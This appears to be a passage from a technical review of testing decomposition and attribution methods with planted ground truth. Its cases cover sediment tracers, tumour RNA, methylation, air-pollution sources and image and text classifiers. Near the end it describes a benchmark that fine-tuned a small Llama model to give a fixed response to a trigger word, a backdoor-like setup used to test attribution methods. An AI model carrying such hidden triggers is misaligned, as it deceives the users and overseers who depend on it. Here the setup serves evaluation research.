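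In *How to evaluate sediment fingerprinting source apportionments*, Batista, Laceby and Evrard (2022) tested two models on 79 mixtures with known proportions. They sieved soils from two catchments in Fukushima Prefecture, Japan, to keep particles smaller than 63 micrometres, and measured the soils' colour and chemistry. They mixed some of the mixtures physically in the laboratory. The others were virtual, meaning that a computer combined the soils' measured properties in the chosen proportions.

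The two kinds of mixture gave almost the same results with both models. Batista and colleagues therefore conclude that virtual mixtures are as good for testing as laboratory mixtures, provided that measurement errors are small. They recommend including virtual mixtures in every test of a model. A computer can produce hundreds of them with almost no effort.

One of the models, MixSIAR, uses Bayesian statistics to give a range of plausible shares for each soil, while the other gets its range by repeating the calculation on resampled data. The mixtures also revealed a trade-off between the two, because MixSIAR's ranges were narrower but contained the true share less often. Neither is clearly better. If the true share is 55%, a range of 40% to 50% misses it, but a range of 10% to 90% is too wide to be much use. Batista and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report both how wide the ranges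 are and how often they contain the true share. Both models identified the main sources, but they did less well when one source made up more than 75% of the mixture.

An average error can be misleading when mixtures have different numbers of components. *Using particle size distributions to fingerprint suspended sediment sources* (2022) tested whether particle sizes could identify where sediment came from. In laboratory mixtures of two, three and four soils, the average absolute errors were 9%, 8% and 6% of the mixture. The average soil makes up half of a two-part mixture and a quarter of a four-part one. Relative to these shares, the error rises from 18% with two soils to 24% with three or four, even though the absolute error falls.

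### RNA from two cancer cell lines

A tumour sample usually contains healthy cells as well as cancer cells, so researchers who measure its RNA, the molecules that show which genes are active, measure a mixture. The programs DeMix and ISOpure estimate how much of each sample is tumour and how active each gene is in the tumour and healthy parts separately. Both assume the mixture equation with two components, healthy and tumour tissue.

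Holik, Law and colleagues (2016), in *RNA-seq mixology*, compared these programs on physical mixtures of RNA from two lung cancer cell lines. They tested the pure lines and mixtures of 75:25, 50:50 and 25:75, after equalising the RNA concentrations so that the proportions would be correct. Because the proportions are known, so is how each gene's activity should change across the mixtures. If a gene is four times as active in the first line as in the second, its activity in the three mixtures has to be 3.25, 2.5 and 1.75 times its activity in the second line.

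Holik and colleagues mainly wanted to make their test less artificial than earlier ones. Many earlier tests had measured the same batch of RNA several times, so the only variation came from the laboratory procedure. Some had also combined very different cells; one used breast cancer cells and immune cells, and nearly every gene differed between them. Holik's team compared five lung cancer lines and chose the two most alike. They grew the cells on three separate occasions to get some biological variation, and they damaged part of the RNA by keeping it at 37°C for nine days, since real samples are often in poor condition.

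DeMix performed much better than ISOpure on these data. A test on clean, very different samples might not have shown the difference, because almost any reasonable method can separate components that have little in common. But both components were cancer cell lines, so one had to stand in for healthy tissue. ISOpure describes the healthy part of a sample as a weighted combination of several healthy samples, and this helps little when those samples are repeats of one cell line. The ranking may be different for real tumours, which contain many types of healthy cell.

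### When the simulator shares the method's assumptions

Testers who write a simulator often use the same equation as the method they are testing. Hemann and colleagues multiplied a table of contributions by a table of profiles, the same structure that positive matrix factorisation fits. Each source had the same profile all year. They then added random noise with a known standard deviation for each measurement and gave the program those standard deviations as its uncertainties. In real air, the chemistry of a source can change with time, some chemicals break down on the way to the filter, and analysts have to estimate the uncertainties themselves.

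The program therefore ran under better conditions than it would in a city, and it still returned large biases for several sources. A mismatch between the data and the mixture equation cannot explain these failures. The good results are weaker evidence, and in most cases such a simulation is more likely to underestimate the error than to overestimate it.

The same problem affects the comparison between St Louis and the synthetic year. Belis and colleagues attribute the slightly better scores in the synthetic round to its cleaner data, which had less noise, consistent uncertainties and fewer sources. This is plausible, but the rounds also used different kinds of reference value, so we can learn little from the gap between 85% and 89% about how much the cleaner data helped.

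Sediment research has the clearest evidence that good scores may not mean good results on real samples. A tracer is conservative if it does not change between the source and the place where the sediment settles. Real tracers often change, because rivers carry fine particles further than coarse ones and elements such as sodium, calcium and magnesium tend to dissolve in water. Virtual mixtures don't include these changes because the computer combines the properties of the original soils.

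Suppose forest soil contains 10 units of calcium and cropland soil 20. A virtual mixture with equal parts of each has 15 units, and the calculation correctly returns 50% cropland. If a fifth of the calcium dissolves in a real river, 12 units are left, and the same calculation returns 20% cropland. A common safeguard is to reject tracers whose values in the sediment lie outside the range of the source soils. It would not catch this error, because 12 is between 10 and 20.

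In *Sensitivity of source sediment fingerprinting to tracer selection methods*, Chalaux-Clergue, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing tracers at Hayama Lake in Fukushima Prefecture. They measured 56 soil samples from cropland, forest and subsoil, and 32 layers of a sediment core from the lake. They used MixSIAR on the real layers and on 138 virtual mixtures. In the virtual mixtures, the share of one source went from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and the other two sources split the rest three to one.

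The choice of tracers changed the conclusion about the real lake. Methods that kept the most tracers attributed most of the sediment to forest, methods that kept the fewest attributed most of it to cropland, and those in between gave a more even split. A local authority trying to reduce erosion could therefore target forest or cropland depending on the method it used. The virtual mixtures could not show which result was right, because the range of contributions a model predicted for them often bore no relation to the range it predicted for the real sediment. Chalaux-Clergue and colleagues think the likely cause is that the tracers changed during erosion and transport. They warn that scores on virtual mixtures may not apply to real samples.

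Laboratory mixtures would not solve this problem, because the blended soil has never been in a river. Batista and colleagues found close agreement between laboratory and virtual mixtures, but both could still be too easy.

A better remedy is to plant the complication as well as the mixture. Holik and colleagues did this with the heated RNA. Including the damaged samples raised the typical variance of the measurements to 2.6 times its previous level with one laboratory kit, but only 1.4 times with another. Belis and colleagues propose the same approach for air pollution, using synthetic data that contain known disturbances. A sediment researcher could remove a tenth, a fifth and then half of the calcium from a virtual mixture and record how the error grows. This gives the error for each size of disturbance, but researchers must still find out how large the disturbance is in nature. Chalaux-Clergue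 and colleagues therefore call for ways to measure how much tracers change during transport, as well as more realistic virtual mixtures.

Another remedy is to compare the decomposition with a method that makes different assumptions. In Lens, Belis and colleagues also used chemical transport models, which start from emissions records and calculate how the weather carries the pollution and how the pollution reacts. These models don't use the chemical measurements from the filter, so they are unlikely to share a decomposition's errors. Using the decompositions' average as the reference, Belis and colleagues found that 83% of the transport models' period averages were acceptable, but only 25% to 34% of their time series were.

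The transport models also have errors. The source contributions they estimated added up to less than the measured mass of particles, and were lower than the decompositions' estimates for most sources. When the two methods disagree about road dust on a particular day, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

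## Finding where a decomposition stops working

An average error covers easy and hard mixtures together, so a user can't tell from it whether the method will work on a particular kind of sample. Testers can find out by changing one property of the planted case, such as the amount of a component, and recording where the answers go wrong. Biologists have done this in most detail for gene measurements of bulk tissue, which combine signals from many kinds of cell. They want to know which cells were present because, for example, the immune cells in a tumour can help predict how the patient will respond to treatment.

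### Planting each cell type at 49 levels

In *Community assessment of methods to deconvolve cellular composition from bulk gene expression*, White, de Reyniès and colleagues (2024) compared 28 methods, 22 of them from teams that entered a public competition. To find the limits of detection, they made mixtures by computer from gene measurements of 13 purified kinds of cell. They chose one kind to plant and filled the rest of each mixture with the others in random proportions. They made ten mixtures at each of 49 levels of the planted kind, from 0% to 40%, in steps of 0.01 percentage points up to 0.1%, 0.1 points up to 1%, one point up to 20% and two points up to 40%.

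A method's limit of detection was the lowest level that passed a test along with every higher level. A level passed if the method's estimates for it differed from those for the 0% mixtures with a p-value below 0.01 in a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the estimates from two groups and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. With ten mixtures in each group and no ties, the planted mixtures must have the higher estimate in at least 84 of the 100 possible pairings with a 0% mixture. Because all higher levels must pass too, a single chance pass at 0.03% doesn't count.

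This rule is more lenient than Armbruster and Pry's rule for clinical laboratories. If the estimates follow bell curves of equal width, 84 pairings out of 100 correspond to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations between planted mixtures and blanks, whereas the clinical formula requires 3.3. The clinical limit would therefore be more than twice as high for a method whose estimates rise in proportion to the planted amount. The Wilcoxon limit also falls if the tester makes more mixtures. With 100 at each level, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations would be enough. The Wilcoxon limit is a reasonable guide for comparing groups of samples, but a doctor with a single sample from a patient needs the clinical limit.

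White and colleagues also measured spillover, the signal a method assigns to one cell type in a pure sample of another. They scaled it so that 100% is the method's highest score for that type.

| Cell type | Lowest limit achieved by any method | Median spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | about 0.2% | about 5% |
| Monocytes | about 1% | 8% |
| CD4+ T cells, all | 6% | 16% |
| CD4+ T cells, naive | 6% | 15% |
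| Macrophages | 8% | 12% |
| CD4+ T cells, memory | 22% | 21% |

The limits also depended on the method. For CD4+ T cells as a whole, which help to coordinate the immune response, the limit was 6% for a neural network called Aginome-XMU, 7% for D3Team, and at least 10% for all the other methods. For macrophages, two methods reached 8% and the rest needed 12% or more. MCP-counter, which averages the activity of a few marker genes, could detect CD8+ T cells at fractions below 0.2%. Seven methods had almost the same average limit across the broad cell groups, 3% to 4%, so a user needs the limit for the cell type of interest, not the average. For example, memory CD4+ T cells could make up a tenth of a sample even if a method reports none.

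A small average error doesn't show that a method can track a scarce component. *A benchmark for RNA-seq deconvolution analysis under dynamic testing environments* (Jin and Liu, 2021) planted two rare blood cell types at less than 1%. The three best methods missed the planted amounts by no more than about one percentage point on average, but a method that always answered zero would have had an equally small error. The three methods' estimates had correlations of only −0.19 to 0.35 with the planted amounts.

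### Components that look alike

Naive and memory CD4+ T cells are the same kind of cell before and after responding to an infection, and most of their genes are similarly active in both. A method has to separate them using the few genes whose activity differs, so noise in those genes has a large effect.

Suppose a sample contains only two components, and each measurement has a random error of 0.2. The standard error of the estimated share is the measurement error divided by the distance between the two profiles. For the profiles A = (10, 0, 2) and B = (0, 10, 2) from the opening section, the distance is 14.1 and the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If we replace B with D = (9, 1, 2), the distance falls to 1.41 and the standard error rises to 14 points. The clinical limit of detection rises from about 5% to 47% with the same measurement error.

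The method takes away from D any amount it wrongly adds to A. Their total is therefore much more reliable than the split, and a user who can't separate two similar components can still report them as one.

Profiles are nearly collinear when one of them is almost a weighted sum of the others. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2011) built this problem into simulated air pollution data in *Estimated contributions and uncertainties of PCA/MLR–CMB results*. They generated 80 samples, each with 24 chemical measurements, from seven source profiles measured in a Chinese city, and added noise. They repeated this with profiles from two more cities, keeping the planted contributions the same.

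They measured collinearity with the condition index, which compares the strongest signal that a combination of the profiles can produce with a weaker one. A value above 5 is a warning sign if two or more sources are heavily involved in the weak combination. With all seven profiles from the city of Taiyuan, the highest index was 40, and five sources were involved. Shi's team therefore used a method with two stages. It first groups sources that vary together over time and then splits the group using only the profiles of its members. The split involved four similar sources, and the index fell to 12 for Taiyuan, 13 for Anyang and 18 for Tianjin. The results for these four sources and for nitrate, in micrograms per cubic metre, were:

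| Source | Planted | Taiyuan | Anyang | Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road dust | 65.5 | 60.3 ± 17.5 | 61.8 ± 29.1 | 57.6 ± 14.9 |
| Soil | 25.2 | 24.4 ± 16.7 | 23.7 ± 26.8 | 20.8 ± 12.8 |
| Coal burning | 32.0 | 34.6 ± 18.3 | 33.1 ± 16.8 | 29.3 ± 4.0 |
| Cement | 10.8 | 9.9 ± 9.8 | 10.4 ± 8.6 | 8.2 ± 3.0 |
| Nitrate | 5.0 | 3.8 ± 0.2 | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 4.6 ± 0.1 |

The similar sources had much larger stated uncertainties than nitrate. Their estimates were furthest from the planted amounts in Tianjin, where the index was highest. Shi and colleagues suggest that collinearity may be the reason, but three cities are too few to be sure, since their profiles also differ in other ways.

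The stated uncertainties were a poor guide to the actual errors. For the four similar sources, the uncertainties were smallest in Tianjin, where the errors were largest. The estimate for nitrate in Taiyuan was 1.2 too low, an error six times its stated uncertainty.

Shi's team also analysed real air from Chengdu, where particles averaged 280 micrograms per cubic metre. An ordinary one-stage fit gave −100 ± 160 for coal burning and 162 ± 111 for road dust. A negative amount is impossible, so the user can see that something is wrong. Two methods designed for similar sources gave 69 ± 152 and 30 ± 123 for coal. These amounts are possible, but their uncertainties are nearly as large as before, too large to tell whether coal mattered in Chengdu.

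### Components missing from the reference

A component with no profile in the reference can inflate the estimates of the others, as the opening section showed. In tumours the missing component is often the cancer itself, because tumours vary too much for one profile to represent them all.

Jin and Liu added colon cancer cells to simulated mixtures of five to ten blood cell types but left them out of the reference. The cancer cells made up 20–30% of each mixture in one set, 70–80% in another and 5–95% in a third. They scored each method against both the true share of each cell type among the immune cells and its true share of the whole sample.

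A cell type's share of the known cells can be very different from its share of the whole sample. Suppose a sample is 75% cancer, 15% T cells and 10% B cells, and only the T and B cells are known to the method. If the method makes their shares add up to 100%, it will at best return 60% T cells and 40% B cells. These are the correct proportions among immune cells, but as shares of the whole sample they are 45 and 30 percentage points too high.

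| Average error | Share of immune cells | Share of whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| CIBERSORT and CIBERSORTx | 2–4 points | 4–11 points |
| EPIC, with room for unknown cells | 6–12 points | 2–5 points |

The best choice therefore depends on which of these shares the user needs. Most methods were more accurate when there was less cancer. EPIC's correlations were highest in the set where cancer varied from 5% to 95%, but a wide range tends to raise a correlation even if the errors stay the same size. Planting only widely varying amounts may therefore make a method look better than it would on a set of similar tumours.

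Arneson, Yang and Wang (2020), in *MethylResolver*, raised the missing component's share from 0% to 90%. They measured DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between cell types. Methods that fit every measured site by least squares became inaccurate first, especially for cell types that made up less than 5% of the white blood cells. Their new method stayed accurate longest. It uses only the 50–90% of sites that the known profiles explain best, so sites where the cancer has an unusual pattern have less influence.

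They also used planted cases to decide when a user should reject a result. They mixed blood samples with cell lines that contained no white blood cells, making 200 mixtures at each 0.1% step from pure blood to pure cell line, or 200,200 in total. For each mixture they calculated a fit score, the correlation between the measured sites and the sites reconstructed from the estimated shares. With a threshold of 0.5, they accepted 93.5% of the mixtures that were 60% cell line, but only 0.5% of those with no blood. With a threshold of 0.35, they accepted 24.5% of the mixtures with no blood.

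The strict threshold accepted 35% of 9,756 real tumours, and the lenient one accepted 76%. Getting results for most tumours therefore means accepting many more that may be meaningless. Even when a sample passes the strict threshold, the estimated shares of individual cell types may be wrong, because the threshold was set to recognise samples with enough white blood cells.

### Too few or too many components

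Some methods learn the missing profiles from the data, but the user has to specify how many to look for. *MetDecode* (Passemiers, Tuveri and colleagues, 2024) is designed to identify which tissues released the DNA fragments in a patient's blood plasma, since this could show where a cancer is. Its reference had seven types of blood cell and six types of tumour, but plasma also contains DNA from other tissues. MetDecode fits the known profiles first and then builds extra ones from the part of the data they don't explain.

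MetDecode and other programs were tested on DNA data from four kinds of cancer mixed into data from healthy donors, at 12 levels from 0.1% to 50%, with ten mixtures for each. The limit of detection was the level where a program reported no cancer or began to name the wrong one. MetDecode's average limit was 2.88% when it modeled one unknown component. The best limit among the other programs was 13.12%, from a program that doesn't model unknown components. The other programs failed mostly by naming the wrong cancer.

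The two programs were almost equal on other scores, with correlations with the planted amounts of 0.964 and 0.966 and a root-mean-square error of about 11 percentage points for both. MetDecode could identify the right cancer at low levels, but it did not measure the amount any more accurately than the other program. If Passemiers's team had reported only correlations and average errors, readers would not have seen MetDecode's main advantage.

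Adding unknown components can make results worse, even when only one is added. CelFiE, an earlier program that also learns missing profiles, became less accurate when it modelled more unknowns than the simulated mixtures contained. In 93 healthy people, adding one unknown component to MetDecode greatly reduced the false cancer signals, but it also shifted the entire contribution of CD4+ and CD8+ T cells to that component. Healthy people have these cells, and Passemiers and colleagues think the program was probably overfitting.

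The fit may not reveal a mistake in the decomposition, as Hemann and colleagues' air pollution test showed. A user can instead plant a known number of components that are missing from the reference and run the method with different settings. With the best setting, the method should recover the planted amounts without taking signal from components known to be present.

### Rare components in a large dataset

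A method that learns its profiles from thousands of samples at once can miss a component that is strong in only a few of them. Suppose an instrument records 10,000 spectra of a planet's atmosphere, and 100 of them contain methane. Leaving out methane raises the squared error by 1 in each of those 100 spectra, or 100 in total. Leaving out a small drift in the instrument raises the squared error by only 0.05 per spectrum, but the drift affects all 10,000 spectra, so the total is 500.

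If the user allows one more component and the two signals don't overlap, the method will use it for the drift. Fitting the drift reduces the total error five times as much as fitting methane, although methane accounts for 20 times as much error as the drift in each spectrum that contains it. The method would choose methane only if more than 500 spectra contained it. In a test with only 1,000 spectra, 100 of them with methane, the method would find the methane, because fitting the drift would reduce the total error only half as much.

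The tester therefore has to vary both how many samples contain the component and how much of it each one contains, using a dataset as large as the real one. If the component disappears, the user can allow more components or analyse a smaller group of samples likely to contain it. Neither remedy is certain to work, so the user should repeat the planted test afterwards.

### Why a limit doesn't transfer

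White's team measured the detection limits in this experiment using only healthy cells, so a method that detects 0.2% neutrophils there may need a higher proportion in a tumour. They also calculated the mixtures as exact weighted sums of purified samples, without adding new measurement noise to each mixture. However, they varied the other cell types at random, which may have made detection harder than in tissues whose composition is stable.

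In Jin and Liu's simulations, the accuracy of the methods depended strongly on the mix of cell types. With five cell types in proportions chosen to make the mathematics easy, eight methods had correlations of at least 0.95 and average errors of at most 5 points. With proportions typical of human blood, only two did. With seven or more cell types in these proportions, no method had a correlation above 0.9. The ranking of the methods also changed with the kind of noise. Of the three kinds they tried, only one reproduced the main features of real measurements, such as the greater relative variation in genes with low activity.

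White and colleagues ran each published method with its own published reference profiles, so each limit applies to that combination. A laboratory that uses different profiles has to measure the limit again.

Users can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the component in their own data. Let x be a real sample, p the profile of the component and s the planted share. The new sample is

x′ = (1 − s)x + sp

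If a real sample already contains an unknown share u, planting a share s raises the total to u + s(1 − u), so the estimate should rise by s(1 − u). For example, if the sample contains 10% and the user plants 5%, the estimate should rise by 4.5 points. Repeating this with several samples and amounts shows how small a change the method can detect with that background, noise and reference.

The profile should come from cells that did not contribute to the reference. Ideally, the same laboratory measured them, because otherwise the method may respond to differences between laboratories. The test can't reveal a constant error, because a method that returns 5 points too much for every sample would still show the right increase. To find such an error, the user needs real samples without the component, such as those from healthy donors in the MetDecode test.

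A limit measured this way can help a user decide which results to trust. MetDecode identified the right cancer in only 36 of 93 patients, but it did so in 16 of the 19 whose plasma contained more than 3% tumour DNA, as estimated by another program.

### Can planted samples change the components?

Some methods analyse each sample separately with fixed profiles, so adding a planted sample does not affect the other results. Others, such as non-negative matrix factorisation and MetDecode, learn from all the samples together, so planted samples can change what they learn. MetDecode adjusts its reference profiles to the data as well as adding unknown ones. The version of CIBERSORTx that White's team used keeps its profiles fixed but first corrects the samples as a batch for differences from the reference.

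MetDecode's limit of 2.88% comes from running the planted samples for all four cancers together. The limit was worse when Passemiers's team ran each cancer separately. They conclude that the program benefits from many varied samples. This is plausible, but the joint run also contained more planted tumour DNA for the program to learn from, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. A hospital that runs one patient's sample with those of healthy people may get a different limit.

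The methane example shows how a test could mislead. If the tester plants equally strong methane in 500 more of the 10,000 spectra, leaving methane out adds 600 to the squared error, more than the 500 from leaving out the drift. The method will then learn a methane component and also find the gas in the original 100 spectra. It would appear to pass the test but still miss the methane when run on the original data alone.

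To check whether planting changes the rest of the decomposition, the user can run the method with and without the planted samples, match the components from the two runs, and compare their profiles and their estimated shares in the unaltered samples. If planting adds samples to the dataset, another run should include the same number of extra samples with nothing planted, since a larger dataset can change the result by itself.

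The user can also keep the components from the original run fixed and estimate only their shares in the planted samples. If the method finds the planted component this way, it had already learned a suitable profile from the original data. If it succeeds only after learning from the planted samples, its detection limit depends on the number of planted samples. Planting one sample at a time and rerunning the method for each keeps their influence on the components small, but takes much more computing time.

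## Attribution to inputs and training data: is the planted cause the real one?

A network trained on watermarked images may ignore the watermark and use another feature that predicts the label equally well. If an attribution method then assigns no importance to the watermark, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly described the network. Planting a training example raises the same doubt, because the network could have learned the same thing from other examples.

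### Two kinds of ground truth

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the correct label from the features that influence the model's predictions.

Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. Most of the timestamped images show cancer, so a network can learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. If it does, an attribution that highlights the timestamp correctly identifies what the network uses, even though the timestamp isn't a sign of the disease itself. That is useful to someone checking the network for shortcuts, but a biologist who wants to know which genes are related to a disease needs an attribution that is right about the disease.

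Suppressor variables can make the two answers differ even when the model is perfect. A suppressor has no statistical association with the target on its own, but the model can use it to remove unwanted variation from another feature and so predict better. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) give the example of a photograph's background, which a model can use to correct for the lighting on an object.

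The simplest case has two features and a linear model. A cook wants to know the weight of some flour. The first feature, x₁, is the weight of the flour and the bowl together, and the second, x₂, is the weight of the empty bowl. The perfect model is

f(x) = x₁ − x₂

If cooks choose their bowls without regard to the amount of flour, x₂ alone doesn't help predict that amount, but the model still needs it. With 200 g of flour in a 500 g bowl, x₁ is 700 and x₂ is 500. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output from 200 to −500, so its credit is 700. Setting x₂ to zero instead changes the output from 200 to 700, so its credit is −500. If the same flour is in a 5 kg pot, the credits become 5,200 and −5,000. Clark and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wilming and colleagues that many popular methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance in this way.

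Whether this is an error depends on which features should count as important. Clark and colleagues would give the bowl no credit, because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target or the tester built in such an association. They reason that users often expect a method to find features truly related to the target. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count any feature that changes the model's output, which would give the bowl a lot of credit. No method can meet both standards here, so two sound benchmarks could rank the same methods differently.

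### Forcing a classifier to use the planted feature

Semi-natural datasets are a form of semi-synthetic data in which the tester alters real photographs or text. It is difficult to make sure that the model uses the alteration. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined a 2020 benchmark that showed dogs and birds against backgrounds that always matched the animal. The benchmark counted only the background as a correct attribution. Zhou's team trained a network on the same images and found that it could classify them accurately from the background alone, the animal alone or both together, so the planted answer was not the only possible one.

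Their own procedure first makes the original content less useful for predicting the label. For a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the labels are random, so the bird in the photograph doesn't help predict them.

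They then alter the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image with a positive label. A classifier that clearly exceeds the accuracy limit must be using the watermark. With random labels and 200 test images, the chance of getting at least 190 right by luck is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

The last step is to define where the credit should fall. A network can recognise a negative image by the absence of a watermark, so credit is also correct where the watermark would have been. If positive images had a watermark at the top and negative images had one at the bottom, both places would count for every image. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of an image's total absolute credit that falls inside all such places. This share should be close to 100%, whereas a method that spread its credit at random would score about the same as the fraction of the image those places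 cover.

### Where the credit fell

For the main experiment, Zhou's team collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species. They trained 100 networks, each on two species that are hard to tell apart. The labels were random, and the positive images had one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. In 70% of the runs, the network reached an accuracy above 95%, and they tested five attribution methods on these networks:

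- Gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly.
- SmoothGrad is a less noisy version of Gradient.
- GradCAM uses the activations of the network's filters.
- LIME hides random parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.
- SHAP estimates each part's Shapley value, which is its average effect over different combinations of the other parts.

None of the methods consistently put nearly all of the credit in the right place. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image. The results depended heavily on the alteration, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A user could therefore get a good explanation of a positive prediction and a misleading explanation of a negative one from the same network.

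The team also varied how visible the alterations were. The only consistent trend was that SHAP gave more credit to larger watermarks. This is the opposite of what a safety check needs, because people can find conspicuous artefacts without help.

When r is above 0.5, the bird is partly informative again, and no single division of the credit is correct. But Shapley values imply that if a network is almost always right, the altered region should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, and its credit for watermarks fell as r rose, as it should. Its credit for the other alterations didn't follow this pattern.

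One objection is that high accuracy proves the network needs the altered region, but the network may also use the rest of the photograph. To detect that a region is unusually bright, for example, it might compare the region with its surroundings. The surroundings would then be a suppressor, and a method that gave them credit would be describing the network correctly. This could explain some of the low scores for brightness and hue. It explains less convincingly why a method would miss a watermark, since a network can recognise a watermark without comparing it with anything else.

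### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues used the same idea on 12,000 beer reviews. They labeled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their network had an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them, and researchers often treat these weights as attributions. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. In the first run, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

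In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were also all "a" or all "the", but at random. The averages over 11 training runs were:

| Articles that match the label | Their share of words | Their share of attention | Other articles' share of words | Other articles' share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9% | 10.3% ± 2.4 | – | – |
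| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 3.8% | 5.9% ± 4.0 |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 4.1% | 12.6% ± 9.3 |

When the informative articles were in the second half, the useless ones got slightly more attention. The large spread in the middle row comes from differences between runs. In one run, the network attended almost exclusively to the informative articles, and a tester who stopped there would have reached the opposite conclusion. The results may be poor because this network passes information between neighbouring words before it calculates the attention weights, so information about an article may reach the final decision through the word next to it.

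The team also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. These models found the informative articles almost perfectly in the simple version. In the harder version, they also selected useless articles, especially when trained with reinforcement learning. A reader would wrongly conclude that those words had affected the decision.

*XAI-Units* (2025) applies a similar test to a language model. Its developers fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table gives the share of credit that each method assigned to the trigger word. The share can be below zero because some credit is negative.

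| Method | Less reliable version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, but their scores are very different. If the trigger sometimes has no effect on a model's output, the output also depends on other words, and those words should get some of the credit. The low scores in the first column therefore can't all count as errors by the methods.

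Feature ablation removes one word at a time and measures the change in output. This closely matches the planted rule, in which the response depends on whether one particular word is present. If the prompt contained the trigger twice, removing either copy would change nothing, and the method would probably fail, as it does with the two-sensor alarm. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them must come from poor estimation by at least one of them, not from different definitions of importance.

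### Planted shapes and the pixels around them

Clark and colleagues made artificial images in which a network has to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, with 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. In the simplest task, each shape has a fixed position. In another, the position and rotation of the shapes vary. In a third, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign, meaning both are brighter or both darker than the background.

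The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so a pixel beside the shape carries information about the noise under the shape. The network can use that pixel to subtract the noise, which makes the pixel a suppressor.

Clark's team tested 16 methods on three types of network. The methods usually did worse with smoothed noise than with plain noise. With smoothed noise, an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network at all beat nearly all of them on two tasks, the one with moving shapes and the one with two signs.

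This comparison favours the filter, since sharp shapes on a smooth background are exactly what an edge detector finds. Clark and colleagues also warn that the moving shapes were unusually conspicuous, because the networks couldn't learn that task otherwise. Still, if a filter that ignores the network can get a high score, a high score is weak evidence that a method describes the network. The low scores are also ambiguous, because some of the credit outside the shapes may have gone to pixels that the network used to cancel noise. A tester could check this by changing those pixels and seeing whether the output changes.

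A newer dataset has the same ambiguity. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same range of backgrounds, so the networks must use the shapes to reach their accuracy of about 99%. The team therefore counts any credit for the background as an error. But a network might use nearby background to separate a shape from the clutter. It might also tell an empty circle from a filled one by the background visible through the middle, so those pixels are evidence too.

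Domeniconi and colleagues mainly used the dataset to test the scores researchers use to judge attributions when they have no planted answer. One popular score, Average Drop, measures how much confidence the network loses when each pixel is dimmed according to how little credit it got. The team tested this score on a meaningless map with a value of 0.5 for almost every pixel. This map dims the whole picture evenly, so the network can still recognise it, and on ordinary photographs the map scored about as well as real attributions. Average Drop also correlated more weakly with the planted answers than any other score they compared.

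The team's own score, ARCC, had the strongest correlation on the new dataset. It rewards compact attributions, which helps when many of the planted shapes are very small. On another dataset, made up of artificial birds, ARCC did about as well as an existing score called ROAD. The evidence against Average Drop is therefore stronger than the evidence that ARCC is better than ROAD.

*XAI-Units* includes images in which certain shapes appear more often on certain backgrounds. With balanced backgrounds, three gradient-based methods put 94–96% of the credit for a convolutional network's decisions on the shape. With unbalanced backgrounds, that share fell to 50–53%. The network's accuracy rose from 86% to 93%, so it probably did use the background, and the lower figures may be correct. For a vision transformer, the share on the shape was only 68–71% even with balanced backgrounds. The developers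 suggest that the transformer combines information from all over the image more freely. If so, the methods' results for the transformer may be correct and the planted answer wrong.

### Measuring what the model uses

Miró-Nicolau's team avoids the problem by not assuming that the network learned the intended rule. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts such as wings, feet and a tail. They measure the correct importance of the wings by removing them and recording how much the network's output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings resembles images the network was trained on.

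They used silhouettes of these birds as images, and turned the outlines into time series by recording each point's distance from the centre. They also made a table of data with three features. The networks don't have to be accurate for this test. The time-series network was right only about 63% of the time, but the team could still measure which parts affected its output.

In the following table, 1 would mean that a method divided the credit exactly as the measured changes did:

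| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the results. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. KernelSHAP may have failed on time series because the setup treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, although neighbouring points are closely related.

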